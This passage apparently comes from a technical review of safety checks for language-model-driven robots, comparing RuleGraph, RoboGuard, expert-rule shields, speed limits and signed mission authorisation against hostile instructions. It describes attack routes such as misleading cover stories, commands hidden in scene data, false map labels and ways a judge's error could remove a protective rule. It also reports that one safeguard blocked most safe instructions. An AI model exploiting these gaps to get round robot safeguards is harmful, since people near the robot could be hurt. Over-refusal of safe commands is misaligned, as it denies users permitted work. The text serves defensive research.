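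This format excludes written commands, but it also excludes some useful information. According to RoboGuard's instructions to the translator, some region names carry meaning, such as `driveway_10`, so the designer would need a separate field for the type of region. A hazard that nobody anticipated would have no field. False facts would still get through, because a wrong label such as "statue" may be a valid class.

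### RuleGraph's repeated checks

Another approach is to check the plan again without relying on the translator's formula. Huang and colleagues' SAFER runs a separate safety model alongside the planner and has another model score the plans. The RoboSafe system uses the robot's recent actions to detect violations and its observations to anticipate new risks. *RoboSafe* reports 36.8% fewer hazardous outcomes than leading alternatives with almost no loss of performance, but the system blocked most safe instructions in Wang and colleagues' household benchmark.

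RuleGraph, by Taheri and colleagues, checks the instruction, the goal and the plan separately:

1. Before the user gives an instruction, a language model turns six general principles into rules for the scene. It writes them in English rather than in LTL.
2. The model matches vague phrases in the instruction to objects on the map and splits the instruction into parts.
3. A judge, also a language model, labels each part legitimate or illegitimate in the context of the whole instruction. It also looks for parts that are harmless alone but dangerous together.
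4. The model selects the relevant rules and writes a goal that includes only legitimate parts. The judge checks the goal.
5. The planner writes a separate plan for each rule. A conventional program tests whether the robot can carry it out, and the judge tests whether it obeys the rule. If either test fails, the planner tries again, up to seven times in all.
6. The planner combines the plans in pairs until one remains, and the judge checks each combined plan against all the rules assigned to it.

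If no plan passes, the system revises the goal or refuses the instruction.

The planner writes an explanation of how its plan avoids each harm, but the judge never sees it. If an attacker's cover story has misled the planner, the story therefore can't reach the judge through that explanation.

None of the 70 attacks from the RoboGuard benchmark succeeded against RuleGraph, even when the attacker could see the system's internal decisions. No attack succeeded on the 97 longer instructions either, though that result is compatible with a true success rate as high as 3.7%. RoboGuard let nine attacks through on the same 97 instructions. If the two systems were equally safe, a split that uneven would occur about 0.4% of the time.

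RuleGraph also handled 81 of the 97 longer instructions correctly, compared with 16 for RoboGuard, because it can remove the harmful part and complete the rest. It completed all 40 harmless instructions in a separate set, so its safety doesn't come from refusing everything.

Taheri and colleagues also tried a version that planned for all the rules at once. It let two attacks through and handled 65 instructions correctly. The separate plans clearly made the robot more useful, but a difference of two attacks could easily be due to chance.

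RuleGraph has no equivalent of Theorem III.2, because a language model judges whether each plan obeys the rules. It also takes more computation than RoboGuard, which needs one model call to write its constraints. With three relevant rules, RuleGraph's planner may need five rounds of planning and judging, which take at least ten model calls in addition to those for the earlier steps.

### Shared blind spots

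In Taheri and colleagues' main tests, every part of RuleGraph used GPT-4o and the same description of the scene. As with repeated translations, a hazard that the model never recognizes could get past every check. If 5% of hazards were missed this way, adding more checks of the same kind couldn't reduce the share missed below 5%.

A false map would also be a weakness shared by RuleGraph's rules, goal and final check. If it lists the person as a statue, all three could be consistent with one another and still allow a collision. The tests included hostile instructions but no hostile maps, so they don't show how RuleGraph would handle this.

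An error in one step can also cause an error in another. Before planning, RuleGraph removes rules that would make a legitimate part of the instruction impossible. If the judge wrongly accepts a harmful part, RuleGraph could remove the rule that would have stopped it. None of the attacks in the tests exploited this.

A designer can make a second check more independent by using a different model, different information, or both. For example, a model could compare the plan with a fresh camera image without reading the map's descriptions. This check would make errors of its own. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of 13 systems that used image-reading models to judge whether a robot's action had succeeded. The best had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

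### Shields built from expert rules

Some safeguards don't need a language model. Rodríguez and Sánchez protect their four-legged robot with a shield, a program that replaces a proposed action if it could lead the robot to break a rule. Experts write the rules in a form of LTL. One rule limits the robot's speed to level 3 of 15 on slippery ground, and another forbids jumping when the battery is low.

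To build the shield, the software models a game between the robot and its surroundings. The surroundings determine the sensor readings, and the robot chooses its actions. If the robot has a strategy that follows every rule whatever the readings, the software turns that strategy into a table of responses. At each step, the shield looks up the readings and the proposed action in the table, then keeps the action or replaces it.

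In 480 simulated runs with a person giving commands, the robot broke the rules 495 times without the shield and never with it. The shield took about 0.1 milliseconds per step. But in a separate test with vague or silly commands, the shield lowered the robot's average speed level from 10.95 to 7.08.

Fooling the translator can't weaken the shield's guarantee, but that guarantee holds only if the sensor readings are correct and the surroundings behave as the model allows. For example, the rules assume that the slope changes by at most two levels per step, and the simulator was programmed to stay within that limit. The zero violations therefore show that the shield works as designed, but they don't show whether the assumptions hold outdoors.

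### Speed and distance limits

A speed limit and a minimum distance would still protect the person on `sidewalk_2` if φ_safe contained no constraints at all. A robot moving at speed v, with reaction time t and braking deceleration a, needs this distance to stop:

d = vt + v²/(2a)

At 1 meter per second, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 1 meter per second squared, the robot needs 0.8 meters to stop. At half the speed it needs about 0.28 meters. If a person walks toward the robot at 1.4 meters per second while it is moving at 1 meter per second, they cover another 1.8 meters before it stops, so the robot would have to start reacting when they are about 2.6 meters away.

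A laser distance sensor can trigger the brakes without identifying the obstacle, so it doesn't matter whether the map lists a person or a statue. This works only if the sensor detects the obstacle, the brakes work, and nobody has tampered with the readings. Huang and colleagues also describe filters that calculate every position the robot could reach and block plans that might take it outside a safe area. These filters rely on an accurate model of how the robot moves.

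Limits on speed and distance can't prevent harm that doesn't involve a collision. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* distinguishes action safety, which concerns physical limits, from decision safety, which concerns whether an action suits the situation. A slow robot at a safe distance can still film someone secretly or block an emergency exit.

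### Authorizing the mission

An operator can limit where the robot goes and what it does by approving each mission in advance. In AuthGuard-R, the system by Chepuri and Srivastava, the operator approves a list of permitted actions, objects and regions, along with numerical limits and an expiry time. A digital signature protects the list from changes. The robot takes an action only if one program confirms that the list allows it and another confirms that it is physically safe.

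Suppose the operator has authorized only the parking lot, the near stretch of sidewalk and the bench. A trip to `sidewalk_2` would fail this check even if the translator had left out every ban.

Chepuri and Srivastava prove that an attacker can't get the checking program to accept an action outside the signed mission, assuming the signature is secure, the program is correct and the software represents the action accurately. The proof doesn't cover mistakes in the mission itself. In an early test, they forgot to specify that the robot could return to base only when its battery was low, so the program accepted a return it should have rejected. It rejected the same action once they added the condition.

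This check offers no protection if the hostile user is allowed to sign missions. It also doesn't suit open-ended exploration, because the operator can't list regions that the robot hasn't discovered. The operator could approve an area by its coordinates instead, but the check would then allow the robot to approach anyone inside it.

### Which measures contain which errors

The table separates effects that researchers have measured from those inferred only from how a safeguard works. The measurements come from whole systems, so they don't isolate the effect on each kind of formula error.

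| Error | Measured effect | Expected effect, not measured |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | RuleGraph let through 0 of 97 attacks, compared with 9 for RoboGuard, whose failures all came from wrong formulas | The core blocks hazards its templates cover; a signed mission blocks places outside it; distance limits prevent some collisions |
| Ban dropped after a map update | None | Software keeps the ban until an operator approves its removal |
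| Wrong object name | None | The core restores the correct ban if its templates cover it, but the mistaken ban remains |
| Reversed meaning | RuleGraph removed the harmful part in the oven case | The core blocks the harmful plan if its templates cover it; a prohibitions-only rule removes false obligations |
| Wrong timing | None | A prohibitions-only rule rejects bans without G; the core supplies bans its templates cover |
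| Action left uncovered | RuleGraph refused the instruction to move the carbon monoxide detector | A core based on the robot's location covers every call that takes it there |
| Contradiction | None | A prohibitions-only rule prevents it within φ_safe; a tested fallback gives the robot something safe to do |
| Invalid output | In LabGuard, restricting output to valid records lowered unsafe events from 28.7% to 26.3% | Templates written by people prevent malformed constraints |
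| Command hidden in the scene | AuthGuard-R rejected 109 of 109 unauthorized actions by planners | Typed fields keep written commands away from the translator |
| False fact on the map | None | Distance limits work without the map's labels; a signed mission still limits where the robot goes |
| Unsafe movement that φ_safe doesn't cover | The shield reduced rule violations from 495 to 0 in simulation | Speed limits shorten the stopping distance |
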